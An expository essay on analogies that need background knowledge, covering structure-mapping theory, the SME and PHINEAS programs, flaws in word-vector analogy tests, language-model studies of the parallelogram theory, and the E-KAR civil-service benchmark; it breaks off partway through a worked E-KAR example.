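# Analogies that need background knowledge: what word-analogy tests miss and what language models can do

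## What an analogy is and where knowledge enters

An analogy is a claim that two things share a pattern of relations, whether or not they look alike. Someone who compares a battery to a reservoir means that both store energy and release it to drive something else. People use analogies to explain unfamiliar things, to solve new problems with the help of old ones, and to argue. Psychologists study analogy as a basic part of human thought. Researchers in artificial intelligence first studied it by writing programs that match one description against another, and more recently have tested neural networks that learn from large amounts of text.

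Most tests of analogy in neural networks have used word analogies, four-term problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" (man is to king as woman is to queen). Many of the analogies people care about require more background knowledge, meaning facts that the comparison leaves unstated. For example, a person has to know about atoms to see why an atom might resemble the solar system, and about companies to see why one company's collapse might be a warning to another. An analogy that only someone with such facts can judge is a knowledge-intensive analogy. A system could do well on word pairs and still lack these facts, or have them and fail to use them, so it helps to know exactly where an analogy depends on them.

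### The solar system and the atom

The physicist Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system. In this analogy, the solar system is the source, the familiar case that the analogy draws on, and the atom is the target, the case that needs explaining. The mapping matches the parts of one to the parts of the other, so the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. With this mapping, a person can turn anything they know about the sun and its planets into a possible statement about the atom.

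| Solar system | Atom | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Yes |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Yes |
| The planet revolves because the sun attracts it | The electron revolves because the nucleus attracts it | Yes |
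| The sun is hotter than the planet | (nothing) | No |
| The sun is hot, and yellow | (nothing) | No |

Nobody who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that the nucleus is yellow. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) set out rules to explain why, using the solar system as the running example. The theory distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). An analogy drops the attributes, such as "hot" and "yellow", and tries to keep the relations.

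"Hotter than" is harder to explain, because it is a relation with the same form as "more massive than", yet only "more massive than" carries over. Gentner explains the difference with the systematicity principle: a relation that belongs to a connected system of relations is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. Higher-order relations, which are relations between statements, connect the system. For example, "causes" is a higher-order relation when it links two statements about objects, "the sun attracts the planet" and "the planet revolves around the sun".

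For the solar system the connections have a mathematical form:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

Here $F$ is the gravitational pull between sun and planet, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are their masses, $R$ is the distance between them, $G$ is a constant, and $a_s$ and $a_p$ are the accelerations that the pull gives each of them. The same force acts on both, so the lighter body accelerates more, and it is the lighter body that does the circling. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun would go round the planet. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution therefore hang together, and changing one changes the others. For the atom the electrical charges $q_n$ and $q_e$ take over in the force term, and the rest of the structure stays as it was:

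$$F = \frac{k\,q_n q_e}{R^2} = m_e a_e = m_n a_n$$

Temperature appears in neither line, so "hotter than" is not connected to the other relations and does not carry over to the atom. A listener can recognize this without knowing the equations. Gentner supposes that a vague sense that force, mass and motion belong together is often enough. But even that vague sense is knowledge that the words "the atom is like the solar system" do not supply.

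Later versions of the theory also require the mapping to be one-to-one, so if the sun corresponds to the nucleus, it cannot also correspond to the electron. The 1983 paper mentions this only in a footnote, as a feature of most explanatory analogies. Without the rule, an inference about "the thing that corresponds to the sun" would have no definite subject.

Gentner's distinction also separates analogy from other comparisons. Two cases that share both relations and attributes, as our solar system and another star's would, are literally similar. Two that share attributes and little else, such as a sunflower and the sun, have what Gentner calls a mere-appearance match. Surface similarity, meaning likeness in words, topic or looks, does not make an analogy better. The arithmetic analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has far more in common with 2 than with 200. People seem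 to follow the same rule when they interpret comparisons. When Gentner asked subjects to write out the meaning of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations. They gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most about relations.

### A program that computes the match

A computer can apply the rules because they refer only to the form of the knowledge, not its subject. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, SME, that does this. It takes two descriptions in a logical notation as input, and in many of the published examples a person wrote both.

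One example compares the flow of water with the flow of heat. In the water description, a pipe joins a beaker to a vial. The pressure is greater in the beaker than in the vial, water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe, and the pressure difference causes the flow. The beaker is also wider than the vial, and water is a liquid with a flat top. In the heat description, a metal bar joins a cup of coffee to an ice cube. The coffee is hotter than the ice cube, heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar, and coffee is a liquid with a flat top.

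SME begins by pairing individual statements without checking whether the pairings fit together. Two statements can pair if they use the same relation, such as "greater than". Quantities with different names, such as pressure and temperature, can also pair if that lets a larger structure match. The program then discards pairings that break the one-to-one rule, or that match two statements without matching the things they are about. It merges the remaining pairings into a few overall interpretations and scores each, favoring deep, connected systems.

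One interpretation matches water with coffee, since both are flat-topped liquids. The other matches water with heat, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube and the pipe with the bar. The second scores higher because it preserves a larger relational structure. The description of water flow also includes a causal link that the description of heat flow lacks, so SME copies it across and proposes that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. SME leaves out the fact about diameters because it isn't connected to any other fact.

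### The steps of an analogy and the knowledge each one takes

SME does the matching and leaves most of the rest to other programs or to people. Falkenhainer and colleagues placed it between retrieving a source from memory and checking the result. The review *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) gives a similar list of steps by Hall, which ends with learning from the outcome, and adds that other researchers wanted to include building the descriptions. Leaving learning aside, an analogy takes five steps: describe the cases, retrieve a source, map, infer and check. In practice the steps overlap, and people go back and forth between them.

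Describing a case takes facts and a sense of which facts matter. A person who knows anything about the sun knows its colour and rough size, that it rises in the east and that it burns the skin, but almost all of this must be ignored for a comparison with the atom to make sense. Which facts to ignore depends on the purpose. In the water example the width of the vessels was irrelevant, but Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that the width of the same vessels would matter if the question were about specific heat, the amount of heat that a given mass of a material takes up for each degree it warms. A wide vessel takes more water for each centimetre its level rises, just as a material with a high specific heat takes more heat for each degree.

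Then the source has to come to mind, which may not happen even if it is in memory. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that people in experiments often failed to recall a useful earlier case that was demonstrably in their memory, and that the cases they did recall tended to resemble the new problem on the surface. Other researchers later disputed these findings. Tests of analogy often skip this step by printing the source next to the target, as every word analogy does when it supplies a source such as "man is to king".

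Mapping needs the fewest additional facts. In Gentner's account, it needs none beyond those in the two descriptions, but whoever is mapping must recognise that the relation is the same on both sides.

Inference draws on what a person knows about the source but does not yet know about the target. It often leaves gaps that only further knowledge can fill. For example, if heat flows as water does, something must correspond to the pipe, but there is no pipe when a hot brick is lying in cold water. The person has to know that a pipe matters because it connects two things, and that the brick already touches the water.

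Checking what an analogy implies takes facts about the target that the analogy does not supply. Gentner deliberately kept this step separate, because an analogy can be well formed and still convey something false, much as "man bites dog" is a good sentence whether or not it happened. For example, the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson recalled in 1958 that some philosophers had taken Rutherford's picture of the atom to suggest that electrons might be planets with mountains, oceans and living creatures. Science-Education-Research's *An example of a scientific analogy being over-interpreted* reproduces the passage. Physicists found a subtler problem. Hon and Goldstein (2015), in *How to Conceive the Atom*, quote an explanation that the length of our year depends on conditions when the solar system formed, as well as on the masses of the sun and the earth. The passage counts this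 sort of dependence on history as an essential difference between a planetary system and an atom. Chemistry teachers still have to correct parts of the comparison. Taber's *An analogy for the atom* notes that the solar system lies mostly in one plane while atoms are roughly spherical, and that older pupils may replace orbiting electrons with orbitals and electron density.

### Who supplies the description?

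If much of the knowledge enters at the first step, a program that begins with the mapping misses a good deal of it. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this objection to SME and to much of the artificial intelligence research of the time. They argued that researchers skipped high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, by giving programs descriptions that people had already tidied up. For example, BACON, a program meant to model scientific discovery, received the data behind a famous law in a neat form that the discoverer never had. They argued that people had prepared SME's input in the same way, and that in every published example the descriptions "were designed in just the right way for the analogy to be made" (quoted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*, a student's set of extracts).

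Chalmers and colleagues anticipated the defence that a separate module could build the descriptions and pass them on. They rejected it because what people notice about a thing depends on what they are comparing it with. Their example was DNA (in another student's extracts, Moson, *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*). People probably keep one rich body of knowledge about DNA in memory, and each analogy draws out a different part of it. Comparing DNA with a zipper draws attention to its two strands, while comparing it with computer code draws attention to the order of its letters. They concluded that perception and the rest of thinking cannot be separated "even in principle".

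The objection contains two claims, and the milder one is better supported. It is that whoever writes the descriptions has already done much of the work of finding the analogy. In SME, a relation pairs only with the same relation, so the heat example succeeds because someone chose to write "flow" on both sides. If the author had written that coffee "warms" the ice cube, the basic rule would have found no match there. SME's defenders give an equivalent case. The program cannot match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions use "louder" and "bigger" as relations, but it matches them easily if the author writes that Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's and Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's.

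That case comes from the reply by Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, which mainly disputes the bolder claim that describing and mapping cannot be separated. They argued that processes can depend on each other and still be distinct. Physiologists, for example, profitably study breathing and blood circulation separately, although neither works without the other. Forbus and colleagues proposed that describing and mapping take turns. In an experiment they cite, people looked at an ambiguous drawing of a creature. Those who compared it with a three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said that both had four. Chalmers and colleagues could claim this result as support, since the comparison changes the description. Forbus and colleagues read it as a cycle in which people form a rough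 description, make a comparison, and then look at the drawing again because of what they compared it with.

Forbus and colleagues also pointed to a working program, PHINEAS, which Brian Falkenhainer built in the 1980s and which uses SME as one component. In one run it was given a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick is put into cold water, and it had no theory of heat. It searched its stored examples, found one in which a flow of liquid evens out two pressures, and used SME to map the two behaviours. From this it proposed a new process, analogous to liquid flow, with temperature in place of pressure. It then worked out what should correspond to the flow path, partly from general knowledge about contact and connection, and tested whether the new theory explained the original observation. Forbus and colleagues counted 88 relations in the descriptions for this kind of problem,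 so the criticism that SME could handle only tiny, pre-selected inputs seems weak. They added that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant and misleading statements, which it has to reject.

Their last argument made the same charge against Hofstadter's group. The group's own program, Copycat, solves puzzles about strings of letters and builds up its descriptions as it goes, but it depends on a table, fixed by its designers, of which concepts may stand in for which others. Forbus and colleagues imagined giving both programs this problem: if abc changes to abd, does Mercury, Venus, Earth change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? SME would need two separate pieces of knowledge, the order of the letters in the alphabet and the order of the planets from the sun, and could then line them up. Copycat would need to know beforehand that closeness to the sun can stand in for position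 in the alphabet.

PHINEAS seems to refute the bolder claim, at least for simple physics, because it builds descriptions and matches them in separate modules with some success. It is much weaker evidence against the milder claim, because people supplied its physical knowledge in the form of 64 general rules and 174 relations and other predicates. Forbus and colleagues also concede that the program's method for finding the right stored example, an index built for physics, was its least psychologically plausible part.

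### Neural models in brief

Nobody writes the description for a neural network. The network takes in text and forms its own internal description, which depends on its training. This removes the suspicion that a person arranged the input in a logical notation to suit the answer. It also makes failures harder to interpret, since a wrong answer may come from a missing fact, attention to the wrong facts, or a bad mapping.

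The simplest such description is a word vector, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that stands for a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, adjusting them until words that keep similar company have similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

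The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The best-known word-analogy method represents the relation between two words by their vector offset, which is one word's vector minus the other's.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, for instance the next word of a passage. Recent ones answer questions that a user types as a prompt. The model represents each word as a set of numbers and recalculates them in a series of steps called layers. Each layer usually mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a passage about rivers than in one about loans. Researchers can record these numbers, called internal activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether they contain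 a particular piece of information.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. This matters when comparing scores because a fine-tuned model may have trained on thousands of problems of the same type as the test, while a model given only a prompt sees the question and perhaps a few examples.

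## The Google word-analogy test: adding and subtracting word vectors

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) at Google introduced two fast methods for learning word vectors from billions of words of text. To compare the resulting vectors, they published 19,544 word analogies and a way to answer them by adding and subtracting vectors. Earlier papers had usually printed a few words with their nearest neighbours and left readers to judge, which is a weak check because almost any method puts France near Italy. The analogies also tested whether the vectors captured particular relations, such as the one between a city and its country. They became the standard test for word vectors, and an example the paper repeated from earlier work, king − man + woman = queen, became the best-known illustration of the method.

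### What the test contains

The questions fall into fourteen categories. Mikolov and colleagues called the first five semantic and the other nine syntactic.

| Category | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens, Greece | 506 |
| Capitals of the world | Astana, Kazakhstan | 4,524 |
| US cities and states | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currencies | Angola, kwanza | 866 |
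| Male and female | brother, sister | 506 |
| Nationalities | Switzerland, Swiss | 1,599 |
| Plural nouns | mouse, mice | 1,332 |
| Verb to -ing form | think, thinking | 1,056 |
| -ing form to past tense | walking, walked | 1,560 |
| Verb to third person | work, works | 870 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent, apparently | 992 |
| Comparatives | great, greater | 1,332 |
| Superlatives | easy, easiest | 1,122 |
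| Opposites made with a prefix | possibly, impossibly | 812 |

To make a category, the researchers listed word pairs by hand and then joined them two at a time, so that "Athens, Greece" and "Oslo, Norway" became "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" A list of 68 American cities gave about 2,500 questions. The category on well-known capitals has 506 questions, which is the number produced by joining each of 23 pairs with every other pair in both orders (23 × 22), so it seems to rest on 23 facts. The test does need some background knowledge, but of a narrow kind, since 8,363 of its 8,869 semantic questions are about capitals, states or currencies.

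### The offset method

Write a question as a : a* :: b : ?, and call the expected answer b*. In "big is to biggest as small is to what?", a is "big", a* is "biggest", b is "small" and b* is "smallest". The method subtracts the vector of "big" from the vector of "biggest" and adds the difference, the vector offset, to the vector of "small". It then returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

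$$x^* = \underset{x \,\notin\, \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \cos(x,\; a^* - a + b)$$

The condition under "argmax" excludes the three question words from the possible answers. Mikolov and colleagues mentioned it only in parentheses, but it matters a great deal.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so a synonym was a mistake. The paper's best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of news text, scored 65.6%. Older public vectors scored between 1.8% and 24.6%. Random guessing from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words would score close to zero. The paper also lists the method's answers to less tidy questions, many of which were right, though they were often slightly off. Given copper and Cu, the method answered zinc with Zn and uranium with plutonium. Given Japan and sushi, it answered Germany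 with bratwurst and France with tapas. Given Microsoft and its chief executive, Ballmer, it answered Google with Yahoo.

### The parallelogram of 1973

The arithmetic is forty years older than the Google test. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed it as a theory of how people solve analogies. They worked with a map of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had made from people's ratings of how unlike each pair of animals was. Henley's ratings fitted reasonably well into three dimensions, which correspond roughly to size, ferocity and likeness to humans. On such a map, the best answer to A : B :: C : ? should lie at the ideal point

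$$I = C + B - A$$

The points A, B, I and C are then the corners of a parallelogram. The ideal point I rarely falls exactly on an animal, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the option nearest to it.

Thirty-five students ranked four options for each of 30 problems. For "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" the options were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and cow ranked highest. Over all the problems, 70.9% of first choices went to the option nearest the ideal point, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A second experiment tested whether two quite different analogies with the same ideal point, such as gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ?, draw the same spread of answers from the same options, as they should if only the ideal point matters. They roughly did, although the differences were somewhat larger than chance would produce. In a third experiment,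 people learned invented animals purely from analogies. The "bof", for instance, lay between an elephant and a camel. People's later ratings of how unlike the bof was to each real animal correlated at .95 with the distances on the map.

These results are good, but they come from a small and favourable domain. On a map of mammals, a relation between two animals can only be how much they differ in size, ferocity and so on, and these differences add and subtract naturally. It is much less obvious that "is the capital of" or "causes" should work the same way. The people in the first two experiments also chose among four options, whereas the Google test requires a search through the whole vocabulary.

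### Right answers from wrong offsets

If a relation is a direction in the space, every pair with that relation should have roughly the same offset. The Google test can return the right word even when the offsets have nothing in common, although it seems to check for a shared offset by adding another pair's offset to b and finding the nearest word. The following example uses five words with made-up vectors of two numbers each.

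| Word | Vector | Cosine with (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| scream | (0, 3) | 1.00 |
| screaming | (0.5, 3) | 0.99 |
| shout | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| debugging | (3, 1) | 0.32 |
| debug | (3, 0) | 0.00 |

The question is "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is (0, 1), and the offset from "scream" to "screaming" is (0.5, 0). These offsets are perpendicular, so no common direction in this space represents "-ing". Adding the first offset to "scream" gives (0, 4). The nearest word is "scream" itself, which the rule excludes, and the next nearest is "screaming". The method gets the question right because "screaming" was already the closest neighbour of "scream". Subtracting the offset instead gives (0, 2), which points in the same direction and yields the same answer.

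The method answers the reversed question, "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?", incorrectly. The sum is (0.5, 2), and the nearest permitted word is "shout", with a cosine of 0.997 against 0.970 for "scream". The pairs are the same as before, and their offsets have only changed sign.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, illustrated the problem with "debug" and "scream" and then measured how often real vectors behave this way. Linzen trained vectors on a large crawl of British web pages and the English Wikipedia, then ran the Google test with the standard method and with parts of it removed. When the three question words were allowed as answers, the nearest word to the sum was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so the method almost never gave the right answer. Linzen grants that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the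 question words. But the test was meant to measure the geometry of the vectors, and a rule that a programmer adds to the solver is not evidence about that geometry.

Linzen then dropped the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of b. This solved 70% of the plurals, because a noun's nearest neighbour is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45% of them. Plurals were the extreme case. Over the whole test, the full method scored .60, the nearest neighbour of b scored about .24, and the word closest to both a* and b, ignoring a, scored about .31. The offset therefore contributes something overall, and the shortcuts did poorly on superlatives. Its contribution varies so much between categories that a single score for the whole test is hard to interpret.

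If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference. In most categories, however, accuracy fell, by .11 on average. The largest drop was for American cities. The method scored .69 on the usual city-to-state questions, such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?", but only .17 on state-to-city questions. Linzen suggests that cities in the same state cannot all have the same offset to it, which is plausible. A simpler problem is that a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. The well-known capitals are better evidence because each country in that list is paired with a single capital, and the score there still fell from .90 to .53.

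Linzen's three sets of vectors came from the same text but differed in how many neighbouring words counted as a word's context. The set with the narrowest window had the lowest score, .53, but it beat the shortcuts by the widest margin, so it provided the most evidence for consistent offsets.

### A harder test and the pull of similar words

Critics suspected that the Google test's categories were easy. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations are split evenly among inflection (follow, following), derivation (bake, baker), dictionary relations such as synonyms and parts (car, engine), and encyclopedic facts (dog, bark; Lincoln, president). In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) note that vectors scored between 40% and 75% on the Google test, while the best vectors from one popular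 family, GloVe, scored under 30% on BATS.

Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by how similar the words in them were. Accuracy fell as the distance between b and the answer grew, both for the offset method and for two alternatives. When the offset method succeeded, the answer was among the ten nearest neighbours of b in nearly 40% of cases. For more than 40% of the questions it did badly on, the answer was over 90 places away. Better vectors cannot remove this limit, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and cannot have its synonyms, opposites, parts and colour all as close neighbours. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a score on such a test mostly shows whether the vectors happened to favour the relations the test makers picked.

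Rogers and colleagues also checked whether offsets agree within a single, very regular relation, adding "re-" to a verb. They used the method to find the partner of "marry" ten times, each time with a different example pair. It returned "remarry" with "apply, reapply", "fiancée" with "acquire, reacquire", "betrothed" with "tell, retell", and "eloped" with "engage, reengage". The other six pairs led to "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the difference must lie in the offsets. The margins were often only a few hundredths of cosine similarity, so an accuracy score for this category depends heavily on which pair comes first.

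Some of the failures come from the rules of the test. The answer to "Snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the method is not allowed to return because the word is already in the question. Other failures come from assuming that each question has one answer. For "trout is to river as lion is to what?", people might say den, savanna, cage, zoo or circus, depending on which relation they see between a trout and a river.

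### Is the regularity real?

By 2017 it was clear that the test was faulty, but a faulty test can still point at something true. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to separate the two. Write $o_a$ for the offset a* − a and $o_b$ for the offset b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score that the method gives to the right answer splits into three parts:

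$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b$$

The part $b\cdot b^*$ is the similarity of b and its partner. The part $o_a\cdot o_b$ is the agreement between the two offsets, and it is the only part the test was designed to measure. The remaining part does not depend on the answer. For "scream" and "screaming" in the made-up example, the sum is 9 + 0 + 3, so none of it comes from agreement between the offsets. In real vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that this agreement was almost always smaller than the similarity of the partners, though always positive on average.

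Positive agreement is still weak evidence, because it can arise without any knowledge of which word goes with which. Country names sit together in one region of the space and capitals in another. Any arrow from a country to a capital will then point in much the same direction, including an arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of the true pairs with those of shuffled pairs, such as France and Beijing, China and Paris. Their pairing consistency score can be read as the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the vectors do not distinguish the right partner from a wrong one of the same kind. These are the results on BATS for the 300-number vectors that Google released:

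| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words barred | Accuracy, question words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow, following) | .686 | .099 | .851 |
| Derivation (bake, baker) | .158 | .005 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic facts (Athens, Greece) | .198 | .203 | .559 |
| Dictionary relations (car, engine) | .063 | .006 | .539 |

The regularities are real, since every type scores above 0.5 and inflection scores far above it. (The odd .203 for facts probably comes from questions like the one about sugar, where the right answer is a word from the question.) The last column matters most for analogies that need background knowledge. Facts beat derivation on the standard test, but with chance removed the order reverses, and facts score barely above the baseline. Most of the agreement among fact offsets remains after shuffling (.170, compared with .198 for the true pairs).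 The vectors encode that Paris is a capital and France is a country much more strongly than they encode, along a common direction, that Paris is the capital of France.

Even the real regularities are loose. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets of related pairs as closer to perpendicular than to parallel. For inflection, the best case, the average cosine is about .3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. They also tested the explanation that offsets line up because "king" and "woman" together appear near the same words as "man" and "queen" together. In their corpus, only 16% of the word pairs this explanation needs ever appeared within the same five-word window. Even for those that did, huge numbers of unrelated pairs matched better.

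A low score on facts is partly due to the offset method, which fails to retrieve some of the knowledge that the vectors contain. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that uses many example pairs to train a classifier to recognise the class of the answers (say, words for women), then returns the member of that class nearest to b. It did considerably better than the offset, and it did equally well whether or not the question words were allowed as answers. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) shows the same gap between the methods in vectors from much larger models. With the offset method, vectors from Google's PaLM-Gecko model scored .743 on inflection and only .118 on encyclopedic facts. With the classifier method, the score on facts rose to .404.

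Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to the internal activations of language models. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) checks whether Athens − Greece equals Beijing − China inside current models, partly with the pairs from 2013. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests a cleaner case, short sequences of digits. Subtracting the vector for 3 1 0 from the vector for 2 1 7 and adding the vector for 3 5 0 should give the vector for 2 5 7, and this arithmetic found the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Each digit has a fixed position and can change without affecting the others. Words can seldom be split into independent parts like this, as "marry" and "remarry" show.

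### Why a right answer says little about analogy

If the geometry were perfect, with the same offset from every country to its capital, a high score would show that the vectors neatly encode a fixed set of relations. It would still be poor evidence that the system can do what people do with analogies like the one between the atom and the solar system.

Each question gives a pair of words with the relation to be used, and every question in a category uses the same relation. The solver doesn't have to find a source for the analogy or decide which of the many connections between Athens and Greece matters. Gentner's systematicity principle doesn't apply, because there is only one relation to carry over. Checking the conclusion only requires comparing one word with an answer key.

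More than half the questions, 10,675 of 19,544, concern grammatical forms and other regular word endings. Someone who has never heard of debugging can still work out that "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to "screaming". The rest need facts, but a single fact, such as "Oslo is in Norway", is enough to answer a question. A system with a list of capitals and their countries could answer every question about capitals by looking up the third word, such as "Oslo", without reading the first pair, such as "Athens" and "Greece".

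The test also gives the solver no tempting wrong answers to reject. The solver searches a very large vocabulary, but hardly any of those words resemble the answer, and the rule has already removed the word that would usually score highest. In exams for people, the question writer supplies distractors, wrong answers that look right on the surface, and the solver has to see why they fail. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) points out that both the Google set and BATS were tailored to word vectors. To compare them with human exams, the researchers had to add wrong options, some of them drawn from other relations of the same broad kind. The Chinese civil service questions in the next section already include such options.

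Vectors must capture a lot about which words belong together to score 60% on this test, where the baseline is near zero, so the test may be useful for comparing sets of vectors. But calling it an analogy test overstates what it measures. Rogers and colleagues prefer the term "relational similarity", which comes in degrees, and reserve "analogy" for reasoning such as the old argument that Mars might support life because it is like the Earth in several other respects.

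### The parallelogram as a theory of good answers

Psychologists meanwhile tested the 1973 theory with the new vectors. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), asked several hundred people to complete analogies such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" and compared their answers with the parallelogram's predictions. A much cruder rule, which ranks words by their similarity to the third term and ignores the first two, did slightly better. The two rules were about equally good at predicting the most popular answer, but the parallelogram was worse at predicting the full distribution of answers. On average, only about half of the people gave the most popular answer.

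Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), a Princeton group that includes Griffiths, argue in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that the evidence against the theory reflected people's mistakes. They point out that people may be poor at producing analogies and still good at recognising them. To get a second set of answers to compare, they put 846 of the problems from 2020 to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, 40 times each. They then recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies on a seven-point scale by how similar the relation in the second pair was to that in the first.

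For five of the six models, raters scored the model's completions higher on average than people's, by at most .18 of a point. Given "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", people mostly answered "youth" and the models "immaturity", which raters liked better. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave the models' answer, "shock", 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", 5.62.

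Liu and colleagues then looked for what the better answers had in common. Using GloVe vectors, which are built from word counts and are independent of the six models, they measured how nearly parallel the two offsets in each completed analogy were. The more parallel the offsets were in the models' analogies relative to the human ones, the larger the models' lead in the ratings. Greater similarity between the answer and the third term did not go with a larger lead, and in the main analysis it went with a smaller one. The lead also tended to be larger for rarer words. This is a better measurement than the Google test because it compares the two offsets directly and compares the result with human judgement, so a word gets no credit merely for being close to b.

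The models outscored people mainly by avoiding bad answers. People's answers were more varied, and many of the uncommon ones were weak. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers from people and models, no model had a significant advantage, and two of the six did worse than people. The models' avoidance of bad answers may be partly an artefact, since the researchers ran the four open models with a setting that cuts off a model's least likely words. The link between parallel offsets and good ratings also held among the most common answers, so it is a more robust finding than the models' lead.

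This restores roughly as much of the parallelogram as Rumelhart and Abrahamson had evidence for. Their students ranked options they were given, which is closer to judging an analogy than to producing one. As an account of judgement, the parallelogram now has support from a much wider range of relations than the differences between mammals, but the support is modest. The correlation between the parallelogram's predictions and the ratings was .16, and it rose to .24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the vectors by training them on 123,454 analogies. A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings.

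The offset method is still a poor way to find answers. Even with the adjusted vectors, its first guess matched a model's answer 13.0% of the time and a person's 9.8%. Similarity to the third term still predicted the full range of answers better by average rank, although Liu and colleagues caution that a few very bad misses dominate that average. There is also little sign that the models themselves use parallelograms. Word representations taken from inside the four open models predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe did. An answer can fit a parallelogram whatever process produced it, so the old objection to inferring a process from a Google test score still stands.

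The ratings also have a weakness involving background knowledge. "Diary is to person" can mean that a person writes a diary or that a diary is about a person. For "biography", the first reading gives "author" and the second gives "subject". Raters preferred "author", and Liu and colleagues think they did so because authorship comes to mind more easily, not because it is the better reading. Other answers depend on facts that change. When Peterson and colleagues collected their data, people completed "Everest is to mountain as Charles is to" with "prince", his title at the time.

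## E-KAR: analogy questions from China's civil service exam

China's civil service exam includes multiple-choice analogies. Most of the wrong options are tempting because they have some real connection to the question, whereas the Google test has no such tempting options. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) turned 1,655 of these questions into a test for language models called *E-KAR* (Explainable Knowledge-intensive Analogical Reasoning). Each question gives two or three terms and four options, and the solver picks the option whose terms have the same relations. About 36% of the questions have three terms. Chen and colleagues left out questions with more than three terms and questions that depend on arithmetic, word formation or pronunciation.

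E-KAR is called "explainable" because it includes written explanations. For every question, annotators wrote one sentence on the relation between its terms and one for each option on why it fits or fails, 8,275 sentences in all. They could use a search engine. A separate team of checkers sent faulty explanations back until 90% of a batch passed. Chen and colleagues then inspected half of each batch and required 95% to pass.

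E-KAR also has an English version with 1,251 questions. Three students of English corrected Google's machine translations, and the team dropped or rewrote questions that depend on Chinese idioms, poems and the like. Problems remained, and in September 2022 the team announced a revised version on the project page, *E-KAR* (2022), with changes to more than 600 of the English questions, about half of them. The English scores in the original paper therefore come from the earlier version.

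### Working through "tea : teapot : teacup"

According to the annotators, the teapot and the teacup are both containers for tea, and the tea goes into the cup after someone brews it in the pot. They judged the four options against this explanation:

- A. passengers : bus : taxi. This fails because passengers have no need to take a taxi after a bus, and the two are simply different means of transport.
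- B. magazine : bookshelf : reading room. This fails because the bookshelf stands inside the reading room, so the magazine does not pass from one to the other.
- C. talents : school : enterprise. This is the answer. ("Talents" is a literal translation of a Chinese word for skilled people.) A school and a company are both organisations, and skilled people go to the company after the school has educated them.
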